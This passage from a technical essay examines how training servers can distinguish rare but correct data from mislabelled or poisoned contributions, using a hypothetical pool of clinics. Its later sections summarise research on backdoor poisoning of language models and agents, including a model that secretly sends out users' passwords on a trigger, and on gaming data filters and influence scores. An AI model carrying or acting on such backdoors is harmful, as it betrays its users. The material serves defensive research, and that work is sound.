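This is a form of self-influence that uses retraining instead of derivatives. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes.

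About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 2.6. The difference is modest, partly because the high-scoring images included mislabelled ones as well as unusual ones.

A second experiment looked for the benefit more directly. Feldman and Zhang searched for memorised training images that each raised accuracy on some test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2 per cent of the training set, had these effects:

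| Test images | Accuracy with the paired training images | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so accuracy on the other test images barely fell. Someone who checked only the overall accuracy would see a small decline and miss the large decline on these 888 images.

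The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which exaggerates the benefit of memorising. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these showed similar-looking things in photographs from different series. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that vary much less. How much a model gains from memorising therefore depends on how varied its data are. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also benefit by combining rare features it has memorised separately.

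### Why the usual warning signs coincide

Suppose a network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05 on two images. One is a correctly labelled photograph of a disease it hasn't been trained on, and the other is an ordinary mole mislabelled as a melanoma. Both have a loss of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and a gradient of size 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for the recorded label's output. Self-influence is also high for both, since the network would get either one wrong without training on it. The survey *SoK* (2023) describes mislabelled examples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable during training, and notes that an example with high self-influence may not help with any test case.

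Loss at the end of training doesn't separate rare examples from wrong ones, because a large network eventually fits both and their losses fall close to zero. Memorisation estimates that take less compute can also miss both kinds. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network, 38 CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25 for memorisation, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

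The mislabelled mole resembles thousands of correctly labelled moles, whose labels differ from its own, but the image of the rare disease resembles no other image, so there are no labels to conflict with its own. A second test should therefore check whether similar examples have a different label.

### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, designed such a test:

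1. Divide the training data at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly, including the mislabelled ones.
3. Continue training the same network on B only.
4. After each epoch (one pass through B), check the network's predictions on A.

An example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch after which the network never again gives it the recorded label. An early time suggests that the label is wrong.

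Maini and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Suppose a positive score means that the model gives an image its recorded label, and that the mislabelled mole and the rare disease both start the second stage with a score of 1. B contains many correctly labelled moles, so each epoch might lower the mislabelled mole's score by 0.4, making it negative after three epochs. The rare disease has almost nothing in common with the images in B, so its score only drifts, perhaps by 0.05 an epoch. With unlimited training the model forgets both images, so the useful information is how soon it forgets each one.

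The researchers tested the method by randomly changing 10 per cent of the labels in several image collections. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. CIFAR-10 is similar to CIFAR-100 but has only ten classes.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
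|---|---|---|
| Epoch at which the network learns the example for good | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Number of epochs in which the network is right | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Total confidence in the recorded label during training | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Number of times the network forgets the example while training on A | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

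In their introduction, Maini and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 for second-split forgetting time, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for measures taken during training on A. In their full results, however, one measure taken during training on A, the network's confidence in the recorded label, does slightly better than forgetting time. On CIFAR-100, the number of epochs in which the network is right also beats forgetting time. Second-split forgetting is therefore a good detector of random label errors, but not clearly the best when used alone.

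The main advantage of using forgetting time is that it spares more of the rare correct examples. Maini and colleagues studied rare groups using CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader ones with five subclasses each. They trained a network to name only the broad class, and gave the five subclasses 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. They repeated this with 20 random selections of which subclasses were small, so that a subclass that happened to be difficult wouldn't distort the result. The network learned small subclasses much later than large ones, but forgetting time had very little relation to subclass size. Deleting the examples a network learns last would therefore remove many rare ones, while deleting those it forgets first would mostly spare them.

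Deletion experiments on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. Removing the examples that the network learned last reduced test accuracy more than removing examples at random. Removing the examples it forgot first reduced accuracy less than random removal when the labels were clean, and improved accuracy when some labels were wrong.

The method has several limits, though:

- The smallest subclasses still had about 16 images in each half, so the network saw more of them during the second stage. A disease with a single photograph is a harder case.
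- The rare-group experiment had no label errors. Maini and colleagues did combine rare and mislabelled examples in artificial data, but all the wrong labels there were on examples from common groups.
- The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has to be suitable. If it is too small, the network learns B without forgetting anything. If it is too large, the network may forget everything.

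Networks can also forget correct examples early. After training on horses and aeroplanes, one network quickly forgot the aeroplanes with green backgrounds and the horses with blue ones. Their labels were right, but the network had been relying on the background, and most images in B supported that shortcut. In the clinics' data, melanomas might mostly come from a hospital that places a ruler beside each one. A melanoma without a ruler could then be among the first images the network forgets, even though examples like it would correct the shortcut.

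The test also can't detect an error that appears in both halves. If the five hostile clinics submit 5,000 images of the rare disease labelled as harmless, about 2,500 of them will be in B, where they reinforce the same wrong label on the others.

### When the errors are in the rare classes

Real labelling mistakes often follow a pattern, unlike the random label changes that are convenient for experiments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* that people are more likely to mistake rare things for common ones than the reverse. Their medical example is a chest X-ray of a collapsed lung labelled as pneumonia. Such errors take examples away from classes that already have few and add misleading ones to the common classes.

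One experiment simulated this on CIFAR-10, starting with ten times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. The methods tested included co-teaching, which trains two networks together and has each select low-loss examples for the other to train on.

| Level of rare-to-common errors | Plain training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 55.3% |
| 40% | 59.4% | 29.6% |

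Co-teaching helped when there were few errors but did great damage when there were many, likely because the correct examples left in the rare classes had high losses and the two networks stopped selecting them. A method's results on random errors may therefore be weak evidence of its effect on rare classes.

Errors of this kind are probably hard for second-split forgetting to detect too. An image of a rare disease labelled as eczema doesn't resemble the correctly labelled eczema images in B, so they do little to make the network forget it. In the linear model, it would behave much like a correctly labelled rare image.

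Another way to avoid relying on the size of the loss is to look at how it changes. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Loss Values*, record each example's loss over several epochs and calculate its correlation with the average loss on a trusted set. They keep the examples with the highest correlations. A hypothetical case shows why this can spare difficult examples:

| Example | Loss in four successive epochs | Correlation with the trusted set |
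|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | |
| Rare but correct | 3.0, 2.7, 2.5, 2.4 | 1 |
| Mislabelled | 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 | 0 |

The rare example still has a high loss at the end, but its loss falls as the trusted set's does. Qin and colleagues tested the method on a version of CIFAR-100 with real labelling mistakes. Skipping about half the examples based on their losses gave 56.0 per cent accuracy, roughly the same as training on everything. Using correlations instead of losses raised accuracy to 60.7 per cent.

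These are average accuracies, so they don't show how rare groups fared. A network may start to learn an unfamiliar disease only after the loss on the trusted set has levelled off. The correlation would then depend mostly on small random changes, and the correct example could easily get a low score.

Factory inspection has a similar problem. *TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that learn what normal products look like from photographs, some of which show defects. One existing method removed the 15 per cent of image patches that looked most unusual. This removed many defects, but also most of the patches from products with only a few photographs.

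Jung and colleagues use two measurements to avoid this. They look for defects in small patches of each image and use a summary of the whole image to estimate how many photographs show the same type of product. Patches from rare products go into a separate memory that skips the cleaning step. This works only if the few photographs of a rare product show no defects, which Jung and colleagues assume. A clinic would need someone to check its rare images to confirm the equivalent assumption.

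### Raising or lowering the weight of a whole contributor

The same confusion affects whole contributors, and two families of methods respond to it in opposite ways. Many robust methods reduce the weight of contributors with high losses. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains the model for the worst case over a set of possible data distributions, so it generally increases their weight. In a simple federated version, known as agnostic federated learning, the set contains every mixture of the contributors' data, and training solves

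min over θ of [max over a of Σ aₖFₖ(θ)]

where Fₖ(θ) is contributor k's average loss and the weights aₖ are non-negative and sum to one. For any given model, the inner maximum puts all the weight on the contributor with the highest loss. In practice the server moves the weights gradually in that direction.

Suppose the ordinary clinics have a loss of 0.3, the careless ones 0.9, and both the unusual and the hostile ones 1.2. The table compares the two approaches using simple rules, one with weights proportional to the loss and the other with weights proportional to its inverse.

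| Weight of each clinic | Ordinary (80) | Careless (10) | Unusual (5) | Hostile (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Proportional to loss | 53.3% | 20% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Proportional to 1/loss | 93.2% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Neither rule separates the unusual clinics from the hostile ones, because both kinds of clinic have the same loss. The choice between the rules depends on whether it is worse to neglect a rare group or to learn from bad labels.

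DRO has a further problem with careless contributors. If a clinic randomly reverses 30 per cent of its labels in a two-way decision, even the best possible model has an average loss of about 0.61 on its data, unless it memorises the errors. The unusual clinics' loss falls once the model has learned their disease, but the careless clinic's loss stays high. Because DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, it will then keep emphasising the careless clinic even though the model has nothing more to learn from it.

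Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience*, address this by subtracting an outlier score h from each example's loss. Apart from an adjustment for small shifts in the data, their algorithm gives each example a weight proportional to

exp((loss − h)/c)

where c controls how strongly the weight responds. With c = 1, an example with a loss of 3 has a weight of about 20 if h is zero, but only 1 if h is also 3. The protection against outliers therefore depends heavily on h, and someone has to design it.

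Wang and colleagues tested the method on census records by predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000. They used three contributors, defined by race. Plain training was right 83.1 per cent of the time, agnostic federated learning 81.7 per cent and the new method 84.6 per cent. The score h was high for people who had capital gains above $20,000 but a low recorded income.

Some of these records may be errors, but others may describe real people with unusual finances. Wang and colleagues note that an outlier for one contributor may be a valuable rare case for another. Their score builds a judgement about which unusual records matter into the training objective, so it helps only if that judgement is right.

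### Comparing loss with class separation

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, add a second measurement that doesn't use the labels. A network converts each image into a list of numbers called features before choosing a class. If the features form well-separated groups, the network can probably handle that kind of image. Wu and colleagues measure this for contributor k by

Sₖ = ln[Σⱼ nⱼ‖μ − μⱼ‖² / (C − 1)]

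where nⱼ is the number of images in group j, μⱼ is the average of their features, μ is the average over all the contributor's images, and C is the number of classes.

A contributor with common, correctly labelled images should have a low loss and well-separated classes. One with rare images should have a high loss and poorly separated classes, because the images themselves are hard for the network to classify. If the loss is high but the classes are well separated, the labels are probably wrong. In each round, the server sorts the contributors into three clusters by loss and separation, and treats the cluster with unexpectedly high loss as mislabelled. It then either drops that cluster's data or keeps only the images on which the model is very confident, relabelled with the model's predictions.

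For the remaining contributors, the weight is proportional to

Nₖ exp(−qSₖ)

where Nₖ is the number of examples and q sets how much extra weight the difficult data receive. Wu and colleagues used q = 3 for CIFAR-10. Since Sₖ is a logarithm, a contributor whose separation (the quantity inside the logarithm) is half as large as another's gets eight times the weight per example.

In one CIFAR-10 test, five of 50 contributors had rare data, and another ten had entirely wrong labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the lower of the model's accuracies on the common and rare test sets.

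| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 64.0% |
| FedISM, which favours contributors the model serves badly | 69.1% |
| FedISM with an existing method for label errors | 76.5% |
| FedPCA, dropping mislabelled contributors | 79.8% |
| FedISM with FedPCA's dropping step | 81.7% |

The last row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper. It suggests that identifying the mislabelled contributors matters more than FedPCA's particular weighting formula. FedPCA fell to 67.8 per cent without extra weight for difficult data, and to 71.0 per cent without protection against wrong labels. On a collection of skin images with eight diagnoses, FedPCA's worst-group accuracy was 54.4 per cent, compared with 37.8 for plain averaging and 48.0 for the best rival.

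The main limitation is that Wu and colleagues created the rare contributors by adding Gaussian noise, a kind of random grain, to ordinary images. The rare images therefore belonged to the same classes as everyone else's and were only harder to see. Grain tends to blur the differences between classes, which produces the low separation that the method is designed to detect. The results are good evidence that the method works for a clinic with a poor camera, but weaker evidence that it works for one with sharp photographs of an unfamiliar disease.

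A network might confidently group that disease with a common one. The clinic's images would then be well separated and have a high loss, so FedPCA could classify their correct labels as wrong. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues mislabelled only data from contributors with common data, so no contributor had images that were both rare and mislabelled.

The hostile clinics in the running example would be even harder to catch. They submit the same kind of pictures as the unusual clinics, and Sₖ doesn't depend on labels, so both groups would have about the same separation. If the model initially classifies the disease as harmless, the hostile clinics would have a lower loss than the unusual ones. FedPCA might then place them among the trustworthy contributors and increase their weight.

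### Looking for similar contributors

A server can also check whether an unusual contributor resembles any others. It can group the updates and reject only those that belong to no group, rather than every update far from the average. It could use density-based clustering, which treats isolated points as noise, or fit a mixture of bell curves so that a small group can have its own centre. It could also group contributors by characteristics they report, such as their patients' ages, and look for outliers within each group.

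These methods would probably spare the five unusual clinics, whose updates should resemble one another. But the five hostile clinics also send similar updates, so the methods would accept them too. If only one clinic treated the disease, its update would be isolated and the server would reject it. Grouping by reported characteristics would help that clinic only if other clinics had similar patients, and a hostile clinic could report whatever characteristics gave it the best chance of acceptance. Agreement among outliers is therefore a reason to examine them as a group, but it doesn't show that they are honest.

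### Reviewing before reducing weights

No single measurement is reliable enough to justify discarding a rare example, so the server should collect more evidence before it changes any weights. One possible procedure is as follows:

1. **Flag.** Use loss, self-influence or distance from other updates to find suspicious examples and contributors, but leave their weights alone for now. Check the loss at several points in training, because a large network will eventually memorise many wrong labels.
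2. **Apply a different kind of test.** For single examples, use second-split forgetting or the correlation of losses over time. For contributors, compare the loss with class separation. Another measure based on the size of the loss would mostly repeat the first result.
3. **Relabel or review.** Ask a specialist to label the image without seeing the recorded label. If many flagged images are similar, a random sample is usually enough to judge the group.
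4. **Reduce the weight if necessary.** Do this when the review confirms that the data are bad and nobody can correct them, or when a review is impossible and the other evidence is strong.

The second test mainly helps decide which images to review first. An image that the network learns late and forgets quickly is probably mislabeled, although it may be a correctly labeled image that contradicts a shortcut the network has learned. An image that the network learns late and retains may be a valuable rare case, or it may have a labeling error that many other images share. These retained images need a specialist reviewer, since a non-specialist is likely to repeat the error.

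Reviewing a group requires checking only a few images. Suppose the server accepts a group if at least eight of ten randomly chosen images have the right label. A group with 95 per cent correct labels passes about 99 per cent of the time, while one with 10 per cent correct labels passes less than once in a million attempts. The server has to sample each suspicious group separately, because ten images from the whole pool would probably include none of a rare disease.

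Luo and colleagues' experiments with rewriting training answers suggest that correcting a label works better than reducing its weight. The hostile clinics' 5,000 pictures really do show the rare disease, so if the pictures themselves are unaltered, correcting their labels would also double the number of useful examples, while reducing their weight would only weaken the attack.

Some groups will remain doubtful because no specialist is available to check them. If such a group appears nowhere else in the data, the server should set a minimum weight for it. Suppose one clinic supplies the only 200 images of a disease in a pool of 100,000, and an automatic rule would cut their weight to a tenth. Their share of the training sum would fall from 0.2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. With a minimum of half the normal weight, it would be about 0.1 per cent, so the precaution shifts less than a thousandth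 of the total weight to the doubtful images.

Giving rare examples a minimum weight is worthwhile only if their labels are more likely to be right than wrong. With two possible labels, an example's expected benefit is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the probability that its label is right, so the benefit is negative when p is below one half. The opposite labels from the unusual and hostile clinics would still cancel out under a minimum weight, so a specialist has to decide that case.

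Finally, the server should limit the total weight it reserves in this way, for example to 1 per cent of the training sum. Otherwise, attackers could invent one rare disease after another and claim the minimum weight for each.

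## Telling careless contributors from hostile ones

A specialist who reviews a clinic's images can find the wrong labels, but usually can't tell whether they were deliberate. The server has to infer intent from patterns that tend to accompany it. Careless errors usually scatter and partly cancel out, while an attacker's errors add up. Attackers may also work together, or change what they send when the server changes its defences.

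### Two clinics with the same error rate

Suppose two clinics each label 1,000 photographs, 100 for each of ten diseases, and each gets 200 labels wrong. Both are 80 per cent accurate, so weights based on accuracy alone would be equal. The difference between their errors appears in a table with a row for each true disease and a column for each recorded one. Ten of its 100 cells hold correct labels, and the other 90 hold errors.

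Clinic A makes its mistakes at random, so each of the 90 cells holds about 2.2 errors on average. The chance that any cell holds ten or more is about 1 per cent. Clinic B labels every melanoma as a harmless mole and every case of psoriasis as eczema, so two cells hold 100 errors each and the other 88 are empty. The chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of unevenness, is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over the 90 cells. It would be around 89 for Clinic A and is 8,800 for Clinic B.

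A specialist can find the pattern with few checks. If they relabel 50 random photographs from each clinic, they should find about ten errors in each set. Clinic A's errors will usually be in nine or ten different cells, and Clinic B's in two.

Clinic B's pattern of errors does much more damage than clinic A's. Ten clinics like A would supply 800 correct labels for melanoma and about 22 of each wrong label, so the correct label would far outnumber any other. Ten clinics like B would supply 1,000 melanomas labelled as moles and none labelled correctly.

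But Clinic B may be honest. Its staff may have misread the labelling guide, or its software may have exported two codes wrongly, and either mistake would produce the same table. If three clinics in 100 have a mix-up like this and one in 100 attacks in this way, three-quarters of the clinics with the pattern are honest, and no further analysis of the same labels can change that figure. Honest confusion between similar diseases also concentrates errors in a few cells of the table. A hostile clinic can appear careless by hiding a few targeted errors among many random ones.

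Coordination is easiest to detect when clinics label the same photographs. Two clinics with independent, scattered errors would both be wrong on about 40 of 1,000 shared photographs and choose the same wrong label for four or five of them. If they give the same wrong label to 200, their errors are connected, but the cause could be a common textbook or the same labelling software rather than coordination.

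How a contributor reacts to the defence is better evidence of intent. The server could vary a cut-off at random between rounds and check whether a contributor's updates keep landing just inside it. Updates that are wrong by honest mistake would not track the cut-off. This test catches only attackers who learn the cut-off and adapt to it. It would also flag the selfish contributors that Augello and colleagues describe, who adjust their updates without meaning harm.

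### When the number matters more than the share

Huber's ε is the contaminated share of the data, which can be a poor guide to the danger of a targeted attack. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed at every model size they tested, while 100 were too few. For their largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The unavoidable squared error in the bound for Huber's model is proportional to ε², which is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹² for that share.

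One likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. A model can learn to recognize a rare disease from a few images for the same reason. Training that preserves rare examples may therefore also preserve backdoors.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on example answers, when they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the finding is limited to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

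In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour, in which a model that runs commands for its user secretly sends out the user's passwords. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. It became common from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, far less than in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

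Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned the web text from which models first learn, then trained the models to work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They gave a 4-billion-parameter agent 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, about 500,000 documents, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once on 20 per cent of these prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it did so on 1.4 per cent. The backdoor survived, but its effect was weak at 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The number required evidently depends on the behaviour and on what training follows.

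Clean data can also affect whether an attack works. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5 per cent of preference judgments were poisoned, but it reports new experiments in which adding clean data made an attack stronger. In one, a language model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. With 100,000 similar clean examples added, it did so for 72 per cent of such prompts.

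Their explanation is that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can attribute the behaviour to either. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the trigger. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated ones leave it at 0.03.

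The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poisoned images carried a white patch and the wrong label, 7. Adding 9,000 clean images to the training data raised the share of other patched digits that the network classified as 7 from 9.8 per cent to 60.5 per cent. For the hundred clinics, this means a server could train a model on one clinic's images alone, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor once it adds the honest clinics' images, which provide the contrast.

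### Attacks that ordinary tests miss

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that if the losses are smooth enough, a small poisoned share ε of the training data generally raises the average loss on clean data in proportion to ε². Making the share 100 times smaller therefore makes the increase about 10,000 times smaller. The poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance.

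The damage falls more slowly as the poisoned share ε shrinks if rare examples carry much of the signal, because a cap on extreme values discards some of that signal and raising the cap admits more of the poison. Halder and colleagues analyse a regression in which the chance of a value above t is t^(−q). With the best cap, the damage is proportional to ε^(2 − 2/q) when data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters, and to ε^(q/(q + 2)) when the amount of data and the number of parameters grow in proportion. Ignoring constants, for q = 2 and a poisoned share of 1 per cent, the damage is on the order of 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, compared with 0.0001 under the ε² rule.

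None of these results limits what a backdoor can do. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million and the model gives a harmful answer every time, the model's error rate rises by only 0.0001 percentage points, and a test set of 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of containing the trigger. Influence scores based on ordinary validation data are unreliable for the same reason.

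A poisoned model can score as well as a clean one on general tests. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent after the first stage of training, and the clean one 58.3 per cent. But with a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts. Training loss can also be a poor guide to whether an attack has worked. When Pallakonda and colleagues repeated one training run with four random seeds, the final losses differed by less than 0.007, but the attack's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

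### Gaming the scores

A filter that removes outliers encourages attackers to submit poisoned data that looks ordinary. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks that get past such filters. If a score rewards unusual data, attackers can raise their scores by submitting unusual examples.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a scheme that pays data providers according to influence. For each validation example, the 100 most influential training examples earn a fixed payment. Many influence methods give outliers high scores, so a provider can gain by making its data slightly unusual. In five tests on images and text, such changes raised the provider's share of the payments to between 1.85 and 6.43 times its original level. The largest increase was for a provider with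 0.98 per cent of the data, whose share rose from 0.98 to 6.3 per cent. Random changes of the same size made little difference in two image tests and raised the share by about a third in another.

If the server used the same scores as weights, that provider would count as much as six ordinary ones. Some methods for protecting rare groups have a similar weakness, because they give extra weight to contributors with difficult or isolated data. Giving rare data extra weight is safe only if someone has checked that the data are correct.

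Whoever trains the model can manipulate the scores too. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, left the data unchanged but altered how image classifiers were trained so that a chosen example would get the highest influence score. They succeeded for 64 to 88 per cent of examples, depending on the dataset, while keeping accuracy within 3 percentage points of an honestly trained model's. With larger losses in accuracy, the success rate reached 94 per cent. They also proved that some examples' scores can't be manipulated in this way. A contributor who disputes a low score would therefore need evidence of how the server trained the model.

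### Limiting each contributor's weight

A cap on each contributor's total weight requires no judgement about intent and works well against inflated scores. A 2 per cent cap would have reduced the share of the provider in the most extreme case from 6.3 per cent of the weight to 2 per cent.

A cap on each contributor's share of tokens protects much less against a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. A contributor limited to 0.01 per cent of the tokens could still supply about 15,000 such documents, about 60 times as many as the attack needed. Limiting each contributor to the equivalent of 100 documents would require a cap of about 0.000065 per cent, which would exclude most of the text from any large honest source.

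Reducing the weight of poisoned documents may not have the same effect as removing some of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. A lower weight makes each of those steps smaller but does not reduce their number.

### Verifying identity and provenance

A cap on weight applies to each account, so an attacker with ten accounts can have ten times the weight. Researchers call this a Sybil attack. Verifying identities makes it harder. Provenance records show where each example came from and who handled it, so if a source turns out to be bad, the server can find everything else from it. Neither measure prevents an attack by a verified contributor or by someone who has broken into a trusted account.

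Provenance that covers only the website can also mislead, because a server that weights text by website gives a planted comment the same weight as the article above it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13 per cent of comments planted on web pages would reach a language model's training data. The filters it tested did not rate the altered pages lower in quality.

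Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources, but warn that filters would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If 100 poisoned documents do no harm and an attacker plants 2,500, a filter has to catch 96 per cent of them. If the attacker plants 25,000, it has to catch 99.6 per cent.

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, turn provenance into a weight:

w = q × v × r × T

Here q is high if an example's gradient is close to others', v reflects independent verification of the data, r is the contributor's reputation, and T falls as the data age. The suggested v is 0.2 to 0.3 for unverified data, and the suggested r is 0.3 to 0.5 for a new contributor. At the midpoints, v × r is 0.10 for a new clinic with unverified data. It is about 0.68 for an established clinic with peer-reviewed data, nearly seven times as much, before anyone compares their images.

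The formula also penalizes unusual contributors who have excellent credentials. Zahn and colleagues scale q so that the most isolated example scores zero, and multiplying by a high reputation leaves it at zero. When the trust signals were random noise, the formula did up to 85 per cent worse than Krum, a rule that favours updates close to their neighbours.

To guard against this, a revised version ignores verification and reputation when they correlate too weakly with q. But verified specialists with unusual data weaken that correlation, so having more of them makes the server more likely to ignore their credentials. Zahn and colleagues found that judging whole contributors helped 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as judging single examples when the corruption was subtle, though their datasets were small, with at most 32,561 examples.

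### Suspecting contributors who are too alike

Attackers who control several accounts often send similar updates from all of them. FoolsGold, an earlier defence against Sybil attacks, reduces the weight of contributors whose updates are unusually similar. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, combine this idea with the more common preference for updates near the rest. If the server expects f hostile contributors, it gives each contributor a score that is the product of two factors:

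- **Proximity** is one divided by the sum of the squared distances to other updates, leaving out the nearest f − 1 and the farthest f.
- **Dissimilarity** is the spread of a group of f updates, the contributor's own and its nearest neighbours', divided by the length of their average.

The server gives the f lowest-scoring contributors a weight of zero and averages the others' updates, weighted by score. If three attackers send identical updates and f is 3, the spread of their group is zero, so all three get a weight of zero.

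The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10 per cent. The results come from one set of experiments with ten contributors, three of them hostile, whose data differed strongly. Clipping limits the influence of any single update, and Ergisi and colleagues combined it with a step that first averages each update with its neighbours.

| Hostile updates | Plain average | Clipping | ProDiGy |
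|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Identical, and close to the honest average | 23.6% | 25.5% | 57.2% |
| The honest average reversed and greatly enlarged | 10.0% | 36.5% | 66.1% |
| Each attacker's own update reversed | 64.0% | 61.9% | 46.7% |

ProDiGy is much better against identical updates, but it loses accuracy when nobody attacks. It does worst in the last row, where the attackers' updates are no more alike than honest ones. Ergisi and colleagues found a hostile update in that attack that was closer to an honest update than another honest update was. ProDiGy also works best when the server has an accurate count of the attackers. Its results were better on handwriting from 100 contributors, 30 of them hostile. Its lowest accuracy under any attack in that test was 79 per cent, while every other rule fell below 6 per cent under at least one.

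In the example of the hundred clinics, treating similarity as suspicious could exclude the unusual clinics. If the server sets f to 5, each unusual clinic's nearest neighbours will probably be the other four, and their updates will be similar because they treat the same disease. They are also far from the ordinary clinics, so both factors would be low. The five hostile clinics would have low scores for the same reasons. The rule would give zero weight to the five lowest-scoring clinics, which could easily include some or all of the unusual ones. Grouping contributors by similarity, as described in the previous section, would have protected these clinics, so the server needs independent evidence to decide whether a group of similar clinics is hostile or just unusual.

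### Delaying trust

The server can also give new contributors little weight until they build a good record, so an attacker must first spend time and money supplying useful data. However, a long record of accurate labels for common diseases is only weak evidence that a later batch of labels for rare diseases will be accurate, and a backdoor may need only one bad batch.

Limiting the number of unreviewed examples would probably work better than a low starting weight. If each verified contributor may add 50 unreviewed documents a month, a lone attacker needs five months to plant 250, which gives the server time to check a sample. Five attackers working together could plant as many in one month, so this defence also depends on detecting coordination.

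The delay mainly harms new specialists. If a clinic joins with the only images of a rare disease, a low starting weight reduces the images' effect when they would help the model most. The server should review those images first instead of waiting for the clinic to build a reputation.

### What a weight needs to know about intent

Once a specialist has found Clinic B's 200 wrong labels, the server should correct them, or remove them if nobody can correct them, whatever the clinic's intent. Intent matters for the other 800 images. If the clinic made an honest mistake, they are useful, but if it is hostile, they may contain a backdoor that the specialist missed.

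Let p be the probability that the clinic is hostile, G the benefit of using the 800 images if it is honest, and L the loss if it is hostile and the server uses them. Using them is worthwhile if

(1 − p)G > pL

In the earlier example, a quarter of the clinics with this pattern were hostile, so the server should use the images only if the loss from an attack would be less than three times the benefit. The benefit is larger when a clinic has the only images of a disease, so the server can accept a higher probability that the clinic is hostile before excluding it. Reviewing the images may be better than either using or excluding them if the effort is small compared with the loss from a wrong decision.

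The server has to estimate p from the clinic's identity, history and response to correction, because neither Huber's model nor an influence score supplies it. If Clinic B learns of the mix-up and its next batch is correct, p should fall, but only modestly, because an attacker might comply too. If the next batch instead has the same number of errors in a different pair of diseases, p should rise sharply.

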